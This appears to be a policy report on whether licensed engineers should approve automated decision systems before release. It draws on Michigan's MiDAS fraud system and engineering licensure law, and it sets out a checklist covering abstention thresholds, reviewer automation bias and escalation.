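# Should Automated Decision Systems Require a Licensed Engineer's Personal Sign-Off?

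## The question, and how a professional engineer's seal works

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or about safety. It may follow fixed rules or apply a model trained on past cases. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims, banks to assess loan applications, and hospitals to prioritize patients. In many jurisdictions, a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the design of a bridge or public building before construction starts, but this rule mostly doesn't apply to decision systems. Some people would extend it to require that a licensed engineer approve them. Others think a licence would do little for the public. Other proposals would hold the manufacturer responsible, as medical device law does, or rely on outside audits and on executives who sign for their companies.

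In 2011, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and its private contractors began building the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was meant to settle as many parts of a benefit claim as possible without staff. It opened to claimants in October 2013. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an opinion of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how it worked. When the software flagged a claim for possible fraud, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and used a logic tree to process the result. It made a finding of fraud if the claimant failed to return the form or ticked certain answers. The claimant had 30 days to protest before the finding became final, with restitution and penalties to pay. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions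 in August 2015. In January 2024, a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in a separate class action, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes individual roles in MiDAS but only partly establishes who approved its release. Clay Tierney, who directed the agency's technology office, led the project. Susan Easton's team drafted the fraud forms, which the legal department and then Stephen Geskey's policy unit reviewed before the agency's director made the final decision. The forms carried the name of a director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, under the heading "authorized by". But she took the post in April 2014, half a year after the launch, when the benefits side of the system was already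 almost fully in place. Geskey, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The record doesn't make clear whether he gave the advice to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

The claimants in the federal case sued three contractors and nineteen staff members. By 2023 only two of the nineteen, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, were still defendants. The Sixth Circuit ruled for both on the basis of qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money from them, and no earlier case had held such a procedure unlawful. The judges said they did not need to decide whether the two officials had directed the making of the forms. Nearly ten years after the launch, this litigation had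 therefore not settled who was responsible for a questionnaire, let alone for the release of the whole system.

Sign-off here means a named person's recorded approval, without which nobody may release the system. Requiring it would at least have put on record who approved the system. It would also have given someone the power to block the release, which Geskey evidently lacked. It is less clear that this person should have been an engineer. Geskey objected that the logic trees did not base fraud findings on adequate evidence, which is as much a legal objection as a programming one.

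### Where the signature goes

People who call for "a human signature" on automated decisions can mean quite different things. A person might sign each decision, as when a doctor must confirm an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment before the insurer sends it. The US Department of Labor wanted something of this sort in Michigan. In September 2015 one of its administrators told the Michigan agency that every fraud determination needed a complete investigation and "may not be made by an automated system", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Or an executive might sign once a year to state that the organisation has met its obligations. A third option, between these two, is for one person to sign each release, approving a particular version of a system before it goes into use.

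The question here is whether a licensed engineer should have to sign off on an automated decision system before its release. A signature on each decision can help one claimant, but it leaves the faulty logic tree in place for the next case and easily becomes a formality. The MiDAS notices, for example, went out automatically with a director's name on them. A yearly signature covers much more than any one system and may come months after the harm. Release is the last point at which a system can be held back before it misjudges any claimants. The signer would vouch for a list of conditions, including when the system must leave a case undecided and who then takes over.

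The proposal would require a release signature from a licensed engineer, not just from someone in charge, such as a senior manager. A licence is permission from the state without which a person may not do certain work. Certification is a voluntary credential, usually from a private body. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States treats the licence as the only qualification for engineering practice and opposes laws that would make certification compulsory, whether in place of a licence or in addition to it. If a private body withdraws a careless engineer's certificate, the engineer may carry on working, but an engineer who loses a licence has to stop doing the work that requires one.

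### From degree to seal

Each US state and territory licenses engineers through its own board, and the details vary. The boards' joint body, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), drafts a common template, the *Model Law* (2023), for legislatures to adopt. The template has no legal force of its own.

The route begins with an engineering degree, normally from a programme accredited by ABET. Graduates of other programmes must show that their education meets an equivalent standard. The candidate then passes the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) examination and may register as an "engineer intern", a status that carries no authority to practise. The next requirement is four years of experience. Under the Model Law, this experience must be "progressive" and of a grade and character that suggest to the board that the candidate may be competent. A master's degree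 cuts the period to three years, and a doctorate can cut it to two. The candidate must also pass a second examination, the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE), and some states add one of their own. The candidate also needs five references and good character. Many people take this route, though not all of them finish it. NCEES (2026) counted roughly 50,500 FE examinations and 26,000 PE examinations in the first three quarters of its 2025–26 year.

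The board then issues the engineer a licence, which is not transferable and is valid only in that state. An engineer who already has a licence elsewhere must apply for another, but usually doesn't have to repeat the examinations. The new professional engineer, or PE, may obtain a seal, which under the Model Law shows the state, the engineer's name, the licence number and the words "professional engineer".

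The seal has force because of the conditions on its use. An engineer may seal only work that they prepared or had in "responsible charge", which the Model Law defines as "direct control and personal supervision". Under the more detailed Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer must have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design, must have exercised professional judgement on everything in the plans, and bears legal responsibility for the work. On that reading, the seal records the control and judgement that the engineer has already exercised over months of design.

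The board enforces the seal through its power to discipline engineers. The Model Law lists fourteen grounds for discipline, including negligence, incompetence, sealing work outside one's responsible charge, and offering services outside one's areas of competence. Anyone may file a written complaint. If the board finds that charges are warranted, it gives the engineer at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, where the engineer may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. A majority of the board can then reprimand or fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke the licence, and the engineer can appeal to a court. This case is easier to make than the Michigan claimants' case, because the board has to find negligence or incompetence but doesn't have to decide whether an earlier court had clearly condemned the same conduct. The board can take away an engineer's livelihood, but the people harmed have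 to seek compensation in the civil courts.

Under the Model Law, an engineer employed by a firm is still responsible for their engineering services, and so is the firm. An injured person can sue both. People who want a seal for software usually have this personal responsibility in mind, because the signer could not avoid it by saying that the company made the decision.

### One licence, many hands

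Not everyone who helps design a bridge needs a licence. Where engineers must submit designs to a state agency for approval, only the person who authorises the submission needs to be a PE, however many others worked on the design. Knight and Leveson stress this point in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* They chaired a task force on the subject for the ACM, a large association of computing professionals. The Model Law has the same effect because it exempts employees and subordinates, who may work without a licence as long as they make no final designs or decisions and a licensed engineer supervises and verifies their work.

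If a licensing rule for software followed the engineering model, only the person who signs off on a system would need a licence. The coders, the testers and the person who cleaned the data would not. That would settle the common question of which of the hundreds of people around a large system need a licence, but the main difficulty would then be whether one person can have direct control of work on that scale.

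The public can also learn less about that person's knowledge from the licence than they might expect. Knight and Leveson note that in most states it reads "Professional Engineer" and names no branch. A PE trained in structural steel and one trained in electronics may hold the same licence, and each must judge whether he or she is competent for a given job. A board can discipline an engineer who judges wrongly, but ordinarily only after the event. The Model Law allows boards to license by branch. Where they do not, the public relies heavily on engineers knowing the limits of their knowledge. That may be reasonable in a mature field with settled methods, but it requires more trust when the engineer is judging a system that learns its rules from data.

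### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers never need a seal. Under what is called the industrial exemption, nearly every state exempts engineers from licensing when they work for a company on its own products. NSPE counts 53 states and territories with licensing exemptions of varying scope.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6747* shows how broad such a clause can be. Apart from its provisions on civil engineering, the state's licensing chapter does not apply to engineering work by a manufacturing, mining, utility, research or "other industrial corporation" if the work relates to the corporation's own "products, systems, or services". "Employees" in this section includes consultants, temporary staff and people supplied through third-party contracts. A company that writes claims software and sells it to a state appears to be working on its own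 product. So does a lender that builds a scoring model for its own loans, although a court might have to decide whether it is an "industrial corporation".

In 2001, the ACM task force found that about 40% of civil engineers held a licence, the highest share of any field, and about 10% of electrical engineers, the lowest. Those figures may have changed, but the gap existed because civil engineers submit drawings to public authorities and few other engineers do, which is still true. Knight and Leveson concluded that virtually everyone who designs or writes safety-critical software would be exempt from a licensing requirement. It would cover consultants and teachers but not employees of companies and government, who write nearly all such software.

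The profession's own bodies dislike the industrial exemption. The Model Law does not include one. Its closest provision lets a firm that does engineering only for itself, its parent or its subsidiary go without a certificate of authorisation, which is a firm's permit and separate from the individual licence. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls on states to remove the exemptions. It argues that the public is best served when someone in the chain of decisions has both technical expertise and an overriding duty to safety, and that exempt engineers have no such legal duty. The argument is fair, though NSPE's members hold the licence that it would make compulsory. It also does not show whether sealed work fails less often than unsealed work.

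A legislature that only declared decision software to be "engineering" would change very little, because the exemption would still cover most of its makers. An effective sign-off rule would have to override the exemption explicitly, or attach the duty to the system's release rather than to the engineer's employment.

### Plan stamping

The familiar abuse of the seal is called plan stamping, which is when an engineer seals work that he or she did not supervise. A drafting firm without a PE might finish a set of drawings and pay an outside engineer to stamp them. The client then has drawings that look like any other sealed drawings, even though no licensed engineer made any of the design decisions.

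Careful checking at the end does not fix this. Under NSPE's position on responsible charge, the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion, and reviewing finished drawings without involvement in their development is not enough. State rules are similar. North Carolina's board amended its rule in 2024 to remove the word "employee", which had limited whose work a licensee could supervise. The amended rule still forbids engineers to seal any plan that was not under their direct control and personal supervision, and it requires full professional knowledge of the work (NCBELS, 2024). In Florida, where electronic seals and remote work have made misuse easier, state board director Zana Raybon warns that stamping drawings without meaningful oversight is a legal and ethical risk. Raybon also asks, without answering, whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that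 an algorithm produced.

Responsible charge would be a demanding standard for decision software. The profession's own definition of plan stamping covers the most obvious way to organise a release signature, in which a team builds the system and then gives a licensed engineer the finished product and its test results to sign within a week or two. The problem is worse for an agency that buys a trained model from a vendor, because nobody on its staff was present when the vendor made the important choices. If a rule doesn't require the signer to join the project at the start, it requires less than responsible charge, and the signature should not carry the prestige of the seal.

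### How near the law has come to software

In 2007 South Carolina's engineering board answered questions about whether firms known as systems integrators needed licences. These firms put together control systems for customers, which are the sensors, controllers and programmed logic that run equipment such as pumps, boilers and production lines. The board's answer appears in South Carolina LLR's *Control Systems Information*, which combines a May 2007 newsletter article with follow-up answers from June. Designing a control system, including selecting its components, is the practice of engineering and requires a licence. A firm that offers such design must also hold a certificate of authorisation and have licensed engineers in responsible charge of the work. Assembling a system from an engineer's design is not engineering and needs no licence.

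The distinction in the follow-up answers would suit software rather well. A manufacturer needs a licensed engineer if it supplies the overall system to the end user, but not if it only designs a component for somebody else's system. By analogy, the rule would not cover a company that sells a general scoring model, but it would cover the contractor that builds the model into a benefits system, with its forms, thresholds and deadlines. Much of the harm in MiDAS arose in the overall system, from what it did when a form was not returned. When integrators asked whether they would now need a specialist in control systems, the board replied that South Carolina does not license by discipline and that engineers must decide for themselves where they are qualified.

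The precedent has limits. The board wrote about selecting components and did not mention code. Control systems act on machinery, so a mistake in one can cause the physical injuries that engineering boards have always dealt with, whereas a wrongful fraud finding harms people financially. The Model Law might cover that harm too, since it defines engineering to include the design of "processes, and systems" that may affect the public's "health, safety, and welfare". But the same definition covers only work that requires engineering education, training and experience, and a board could reasonably reply that a logic tree for unemployment claims does not require them.

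No known jurisdiction currently requires a licensed engineer to sign for an automated decision system, though one may exist. The engineering bodies that have taken positions on AI instead address engineers' use of it as a tool. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI cannot be accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's judgement. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written by Cortis, Edman and colleagues for the federation Engineers Europe, says that engineers in many European countries have authority to sign off work and cannot delegate this responsibility to a tool. Both documents would apply to an engineer who let a language model draft the calculations for a bridge, but they would not have covered MiDAS.

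Canada's federal government has a rule much closer to a release signature, though the person responsible needs no professional licence. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another person named by the department's head, must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before the system goes into production. The directive covers systems that help an official decide as well as those that make the decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. For some impact levels, the law firm Osler notes, the department's head or the Treasury Board itself may have to give approval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*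 proposed that the assistant deputy minister also approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and submit it before production. These measures would answer the question MiDAS left open by naming someone responsible, but that person is a senior civil servant who need not understand how the system works and has no professional licence to lose over it.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations, both the providers that develop high-risk systems and the deployers that use them. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law this summer delayed them until 2 December 2027.

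## What would be signed: a checklist for abstention and escalation

For an automated decision system, the equivalent of an engineer's sealed drawings would be a deployment checklist, a list of conditions that someone must show, with evidence, have been met before the system goes into use. Some conditions would cover ordinary matters such as security. The ones that matter most to claimants would cover which cases the system should not decide and what happens to those cases instead.

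A system abstains when it declines to decide a case, usually because its confidence is too low. The escalation path takes abstained, disputed or faulty cases to a person with the time and authority to decide them. MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, did nearly the opposite of abstaining when it treated an unreturned questionnaire as fraud. One more fixed rule could have sent those claims to staff, so abstention doesn't require machine learning, although most of the theory comes from that field.

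### How a system abstains

A trained model usually produces a score along with its answer. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system decides the case; otherwise, it passes the case on. The score is often the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed using this score for neural networks in 2017, according to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026).

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. Selective error is the error rate among those cases.

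coverage = cases decided ÷ all cases

selective error = wrong decisions ÷ cases decided

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives a more general formula, R = E[l(h(X), Y) · g(X)] ÷ φ. Here h(X) is the system's decision on a case, Y is the correct decision, g(X) is 1 if the system decides and 0 if it abstains, and φ is the coverage. The loss l measures how bad a mistake is. If every mistake has a loss of 1, R is the selective error. But an agency could, and probably should, set the loss according to the damage a mistake does, for example by giving a wrongful fraud finding a loss of 20 and a small overpayment a loss of 1.

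Raising the threshold lowers coverage, because fewer scores reach it. The effect on selective error depends on which cases drop out. Suppose the system decides a share φ of all cases with an error rate of R, and a higher threshold removes a share b of all cases, in which the error rate is e. The new selective error is (φR − be) ÷ (φ − b), which is smaller than R only if e is larger than R. So a higher threshold helps only when the system tends to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong.

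### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and its system would get 6,000 of them wrong if it decided them all. Instead, the system abstains on the 15,000 claims with the lowest scores, of which it would have gotten 3,300 (22%) wrong. It decides the other 85,000 and gets 2,700 wrong, so coverage is 85% and selective error is 3.2%, down from 6%.

Somebody still has to decide the 15,000 claims, which takes 5,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If a reviewer spends 1,400 hours a year on cases, the agency needs about 3.6 reviewers. The total number of errors then depends on how well they work.

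| Arrangement | System's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides every claim | 6,000 | none | 6,000 |
| Reviewers err on 10% of the abstained claims | 2,700 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| Reviewers copy the system's suggestion half the time | 2,700 | 2,400 | 5,100 |
| Reviewers always copy the suggestion | 2,700 | 3,300 | 6,000 |
| Abstention at random, reviewers err on 10% | 5,100 | 1,500 | 6,600 |

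If the reviewers always copy what the system would have decided, the agency pays for 5,000 hours of review and still has all 6,000 errors. The selective error remains 3.2% throughout, so a report that gave only this figure would not show the failure. The random case, in which the scores carry no information, is worse because the system passes on its good decisions as readily as its bad ones, and the reviewers introduce more mistakes than they remove.

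Suppose the agency hires only two reviewers. They have 2,800 hours between them, or about 11 minutes per claim. They can hurry, but if their error rate reaches 22%, the whole gain is lost. If they keep to 20 minutes per claim, they decide 8,400 claims and leave 6,600 people waiting at the end of the year.

A stricter threshold can also increase total errors. Suppose the agency raises it so that the system abstains on another 10,000 claims, 600 of which it would have decided wrongly. Selective error falls again, to 2.8%. But reviewers who err on 10% of these claims make 1,000 mistakes instead of the system's 600, so total errors rise from 4,200 to 4,600, and the agency now needs six reviewers. It should refer more cases to staff only as long as they would decide them more accurately than the system. To find that point, the agency has to measure error rates for its reviewers as well as its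 software, and agencies may be less willing to measure their reviewers.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

A recent experiment shows how badly a threshold can fail. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, now an old model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. Yorke tested eight configurations, which varied in features such as whether the prompt gave examples or asked for reasoning first, and applied the same rule to all of them, flagging any output that scored below 0.99 for human review.

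In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of outputs. Accuracy was 69.6% overall and 83.6% among unflagged outputs, so selective error was 16.4%. The flagged outputs must have disagreed with the human coders more than half the time, as they should if the score is useful. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the same rule flagged 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy was 68.7% among the rest and 68.5% overall. Nearly every output, including the wrong ones, had a score close to one. Across the eight configurations, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41%, although overall accuracy differed by only about two percentage points.

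The result may be partly due to Yorke's procedure reading the score at one selected point in the output, which could fall before the final answer when reasoning came first. So it doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But it is still worrying for someone asked to approve a system, because an agency could make the same mistake and truthfully tell the public that people review its uncertain cases.

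Agreement between versions of a system is a weak substitute for a good score. All eight configurations agreed on a label for 191 questions that the human coders had labeled differently, though the coders may sometimes have been wrong, since many questions touch several topics. Yorke then dropped every question on which the configurations disagreed. This raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed, and removed half of the questions about public lands. A supplier could honestly advertise the 79% if it also stated the coverage and the kind of case it had left out.

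A system can also fail on cases it doesn't flag. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used for detecting sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of admissions but still missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

### Setting the threshold

An agency can start from the error it will accept or from the staff it has. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) states both as formal problems. The first is to set a maximum selective error and find the system with the highest coverage. The second is to set a minimum coverage and find the system with the lowest selective error. Starting from coverage is easy. To have the system decide 85% of claims, the agency scores claims kept out of training and sets the threshold at the 15th percentile of the scores. An agency with a fixed budget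 for reviewers will be drawn to this method, but it doesn't guarantee an acceptable level of error.

Choosing a threshold to meet an error ceiling requires more statistics, because a low error rate in a small test may be luck. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a method for choosing a threshold that keeps selective error below a stated ceiling with a stated probability. The method counts errors only among the test cases that pass the threshold and applies an exact binomial bound. The paper demonstrates this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with a ceiling of 15% and at most a 10% chance that the guarantee fails.

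A larger test limits the true error rate more tightly. If the invented agency found 54 errors among 1,700 decided claims, a rate of 3.2%, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was no more than about 4%. If it found 6 errors among 200 claims, a slightly lower rate of 3%, the true rate could still be close to 6%. Any such guarantee also depends on next year's claims resembling the test claims, which no test before release can establish.

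### How often language models guess

An agency building a claims system today may well use a large language model. These models can abstain by answering that they don't know, but for years they rarely did so when they should have. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models of the time on questions that had no good answer, such as mathematics problems with a missing quantity. The models failed to abstain properly on most of the datasets. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but abstention worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models carry internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain in their answers. This suggests that developers could use those signs.

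All the models in those papers have successors, and the results have changed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions from fields such as law, health and business and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

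In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. So a leading model can have a low guessing rate, though one might have concluded otherwise in 2025, but several of the strongest do not. The rate also doesn't measure knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%.

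These results translate roughly into coverage and selective error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and, judging from its net score of 67, about 12% wrongly. If partial answers count as undecided, its coverage is about 91% and its selective error 13%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and 4 or 5% wrongly, for a coverage of about 62% and a selective error of about 7%. Carbon would send four times as many cases to reviewers, so which model is better for an agency depends on how many reviewers it has. The questions test factual recall, though, so an agency would have to repeat the exercise on its own claims.

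The signer would also have to ask how a supplier arrived at its figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the model's performance. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the model's rate at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The two tests evidently measure different things under one name, so a supplier could report either result if the checklist required only "the hallucination rate".

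### Reviewers who defer to the machine

The hypothetical agency gains from abstention only if its reviewers think for themselves, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone click a button. Fourteen emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them.

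One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less closely at other evidence. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When people do depart from a machine's advice, they often make the decision worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

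Newer work supports this and adds detail about when people defer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. According to the report, the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. An agency can act most directly on the finding about effort. If a reviewer can accept a suggestion with one click but must write three paragraphs to reject it, the agency's own design makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

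In most of the research that Green reviews, people see a recommendation in every case. When a system abstains, however, the agency can hide its suggestion from the reviewer. This won't fully remove the system's influence, because a claim marked "possible fraud" already gives the reviewer a strong hint. If the suggestion is visible, copying it will feel sensible. Even among the invented agency's abstained claims, the system would be right 78% of the time, so a reviewer who always agreed with it would seldom meet an obvious mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds that it is difficult to give useful help to people who are judging an AI system they know is usually right.

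*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", which are interface features that make people think about a case before they accept advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers when managers count cases per hour. These remedies are reasonable, but an agency would have to try them on its own staff to find out whether they work there.

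Green also objects that requiring a person to oversee the algorithm reassures the public and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. A release signature could counter this if the signer had to vouch for the reviewers' working conditions as well as the software, but a signature covering only the software would just reassure the public further.

### The checklist

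Yorke proposes a short assurance record for public bodies, with entries for the tested version, the cases left out of the test, the review rule and the triggers for further action. Kandikatla and Radeljić list escalation protocols, rollback procedures and a formal approval before release. Neither proposal comes with a trial showing that it prevents errors, and people dispute how much checklists help even in surgery, where they have been used for many years. The eight conditions below draw on both proposals and on the arithmetic for the invented agency.

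1. The agency can justify its threshold. The signer should see coverage and selective error at several thresholds, measured on recent claims that played no part in training the system or choosing the threshold, with the number of claims behind each figure. The signer also needs the reviewers' error rate on similar claims and an account of where the confidence score comes from.

2. Error rates are acceptable for each group of claimants. An average can hide a great deal. Suppose 10,000 of the invented agency's claims come from people with irregular work, and the system confidently decides 9,500 of them with 760 errors. That is an error rate of 8%, against 2.6% for everybody else, and the overall selective error is still 3.2%. The evidence should therefore give coverage and selective error for every group, including how many test claims each figure rests on.

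3. Enough reviewers are in post. The agency should time its staff on real cases and forecast the load for a bad month as well as for an average one. If its flagged share could move as far as it did in Yorke's experiment, the same 100,000 claims might need a fifth of one reviewer's time or nearly ten reviewers.

4. Reviewers reach their own decisions. The best evidence would be a trial in which the agency plants cases with wrong suggestions among ordinary ones and records how many the reviewers correct. Their written targets belong in the file too, because a quota of six cases an hour leaves ten minutes for each, whatever the training manual says.

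5. Each escalated case has a time limit, and a person deals with any case that exceeds it. The signer should ask to see what the software does on the day after the deadline. In a badly designed system it falls back on the decision it was not confident enough to make in the first place.

6. A claimant does not suffer because a case is waiting. The agency must say whether payments continue in the meantime, and show the notices it will send and how well claimants understood them in a test. The same item should cover people who dispute a decision that the system made with high confidence, since abstention does nothing for the 2,700 errors there. Green points out that a right to ask for human review puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom do not know that the right exists.

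7. A named person can stop the system. The evidence is a written authority and the record of a rehearsal in which this person switched the system off and staff took over its work. British transparency records, as Yorke notes, name an accountable role and not an individual. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend their use under certain risk conditions, but somebody in the building still needs to know that the decision is theirs.

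8. The approval lists the changes that end it. These should include a new model, prompt, threshold or claim form, a change in benefit law, and a marked shift in the share of cases passed on or overturned. Small updates can matter. The guessing rate went from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra, and for Gemini 4 Carbon it is 11% at the high reasoning setting but 4% at the medium one. A supplier may even change a model without changing its name. When Yorke repeated a test after five months, the label used to call the model did not fix a version, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the model itself.

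A signer needs a fair knowledge of statistics to judge the threshold, the error rates by group and the effect of an update. An engineer or a statistician might have it. Staffing, payments to waiting claimants and the power to switch the system off are matters for management and lawyers, and a licensed engineer in a technology office would often have no say over them. The engineer could check that the agency had made these arrangements and refuse to sign if it hadn't, but could not hire a missing reviewer. Green proposes that a democratic process, rather than an engineer or a manager, approve the use of an algorithm before it starts. The agency would first publish its reasons for using the algorithm and evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would review them.

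## The case for licensing the engineers who approve AI systems

An engineer who finds that an agency has hired too few reviewers can refuse to sign, but an ordinary employee who refuses may lose their job. Supporters of licensing think it would change this, because the engineer would owe the public a legal duty that outranked the employer's wishes and could lose the right to do the work for neglecting it. People harmed by the system might also be able to sue the engineer.

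AI developers have no such duty at present. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resemble the principles of medical ethics. But medicine also has boards that punish doctors who ignore its principles, whereas private AI companies and their staff owe their main duties to shareholders. The paper adds that developers who put the public first often face serious personal consequences.

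### What the engineers' society asks for

NSPE, the American society of licensed engineers, holds that people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. The version it adopted in September 2023 applied these standards only to people who design, develop or oversee such systems (NSPE, 2023). Adding people who deploy them matters for public agencies, which often buy their systems, because the position now covers the agency's own technical lead as well as the vendor's.

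However, "public safety" may leave out a lot. NSPE lists energy, water, healthcare, transportation and infrastructure as critical fields. A system that prioritizes patients clearly falls within them, but one that decides benefit claims or loans may not, even though the same statement asks AI professionals to address bias and privacy.

NSPE's *Response to Docket ID No. NIST-2021-0004, Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) describes the job more clearly. It is a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, which was then drafting guidance on managing the risks of AI. NSPE asked for a responsible individual with authority to "approve or reject the process, methodology, or other characteristics" of a project, who would also answer for bias, ethics and safety. This person could be a professional engineer or someone who had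 qualified by education, examination and experience through a reputable professional or industry organisation, so a private certificate could take the place of a licence. NSPE assured NIST that a person with such credentials "will prioritize safety over profit or a rush to innovation", but gave no evidence for this.

In *Emerging Technology*, a guide for policymakers, NSPE also recommends requiring developers to demonstrate safe operation before launching any technology that could affect the public, and having a licensed engineer or another qualified third party verify the demonstration. Other licensed engineers would be in responsible charge of critical areas throughout development. The technology should carry a demonstrably lower risk of injury or death than the conventional alternative, and meet a stricter standard where people cannot override it. When the Office of Management and Budget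 suggested that federal agencies use voluntary standards for AI, NSPE objected that developers could then ignore the effects on the public, and again proposed verification under a professional engineer.

The engineer on the project knows how the team made its choices but depends on the company for a salary. An outside verifier is more independent but sees mostly the finished product, and approving a design on that basis is how plan stamping happens. The verifier can avoid being accused of this by vouching only for the tests and leaving responsibility for the design with the engineer who supervised it.

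### The truck at Goonyella Riverside

Steve Yates, a professional engineer, opens NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026) with a 2023 incident at Goonyella Riverside, a BHP coal mine in Queensland, Australia. An excavator operator was working among driverless haul trucks when the trucks lost contact with their central systems. He lowered his bucket to the ground and left the cab. As he was returning, the trucks reconnected, and one started up and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, and the state's mines inspectorate investigated.

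Yates asks under what authority the truck resumed driving itself, and whether anyone could reconstruct the sequence from the evidence. In older industrial plants, a controller beside the machine holds the operating logic and the safety rules, so the process stays safe when the network fails. Newer systems often make decisions on the machine but keep the rules and records in a remote data centre. Even a link that works 99.9% of the time can be down for almost nine hours a year. Yates wants engineers who review such designs to ask for a specification of how the system operates when the link is down, and to record a missing specification as a finding.

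In the deployment checklist's terms, the danger at the mine came when the trucks stopped abstaining. A benefits system could fail in much the same way if it resumed deciding cases after an outage before anyone had checked the claims staff had left half finished. The incident is a good argument for having a trained person review a design before release. It is weaker evidence for requiring a licence, since Yates doesn't say whether a licensed engineer had approved the trucks, and an unlicensed specialist in control systems could have raised the same question.

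Another of Yates's examples better supports licensing. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her more than 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Cruise left the dragging out of its mandatory report to the federal road safety regulator, and the omission led to a criminal charge and a $500,000 fine. A licensed engineer who had to sign that report would have had a strong personal reason to include the dragging.

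### Sharma's proposal

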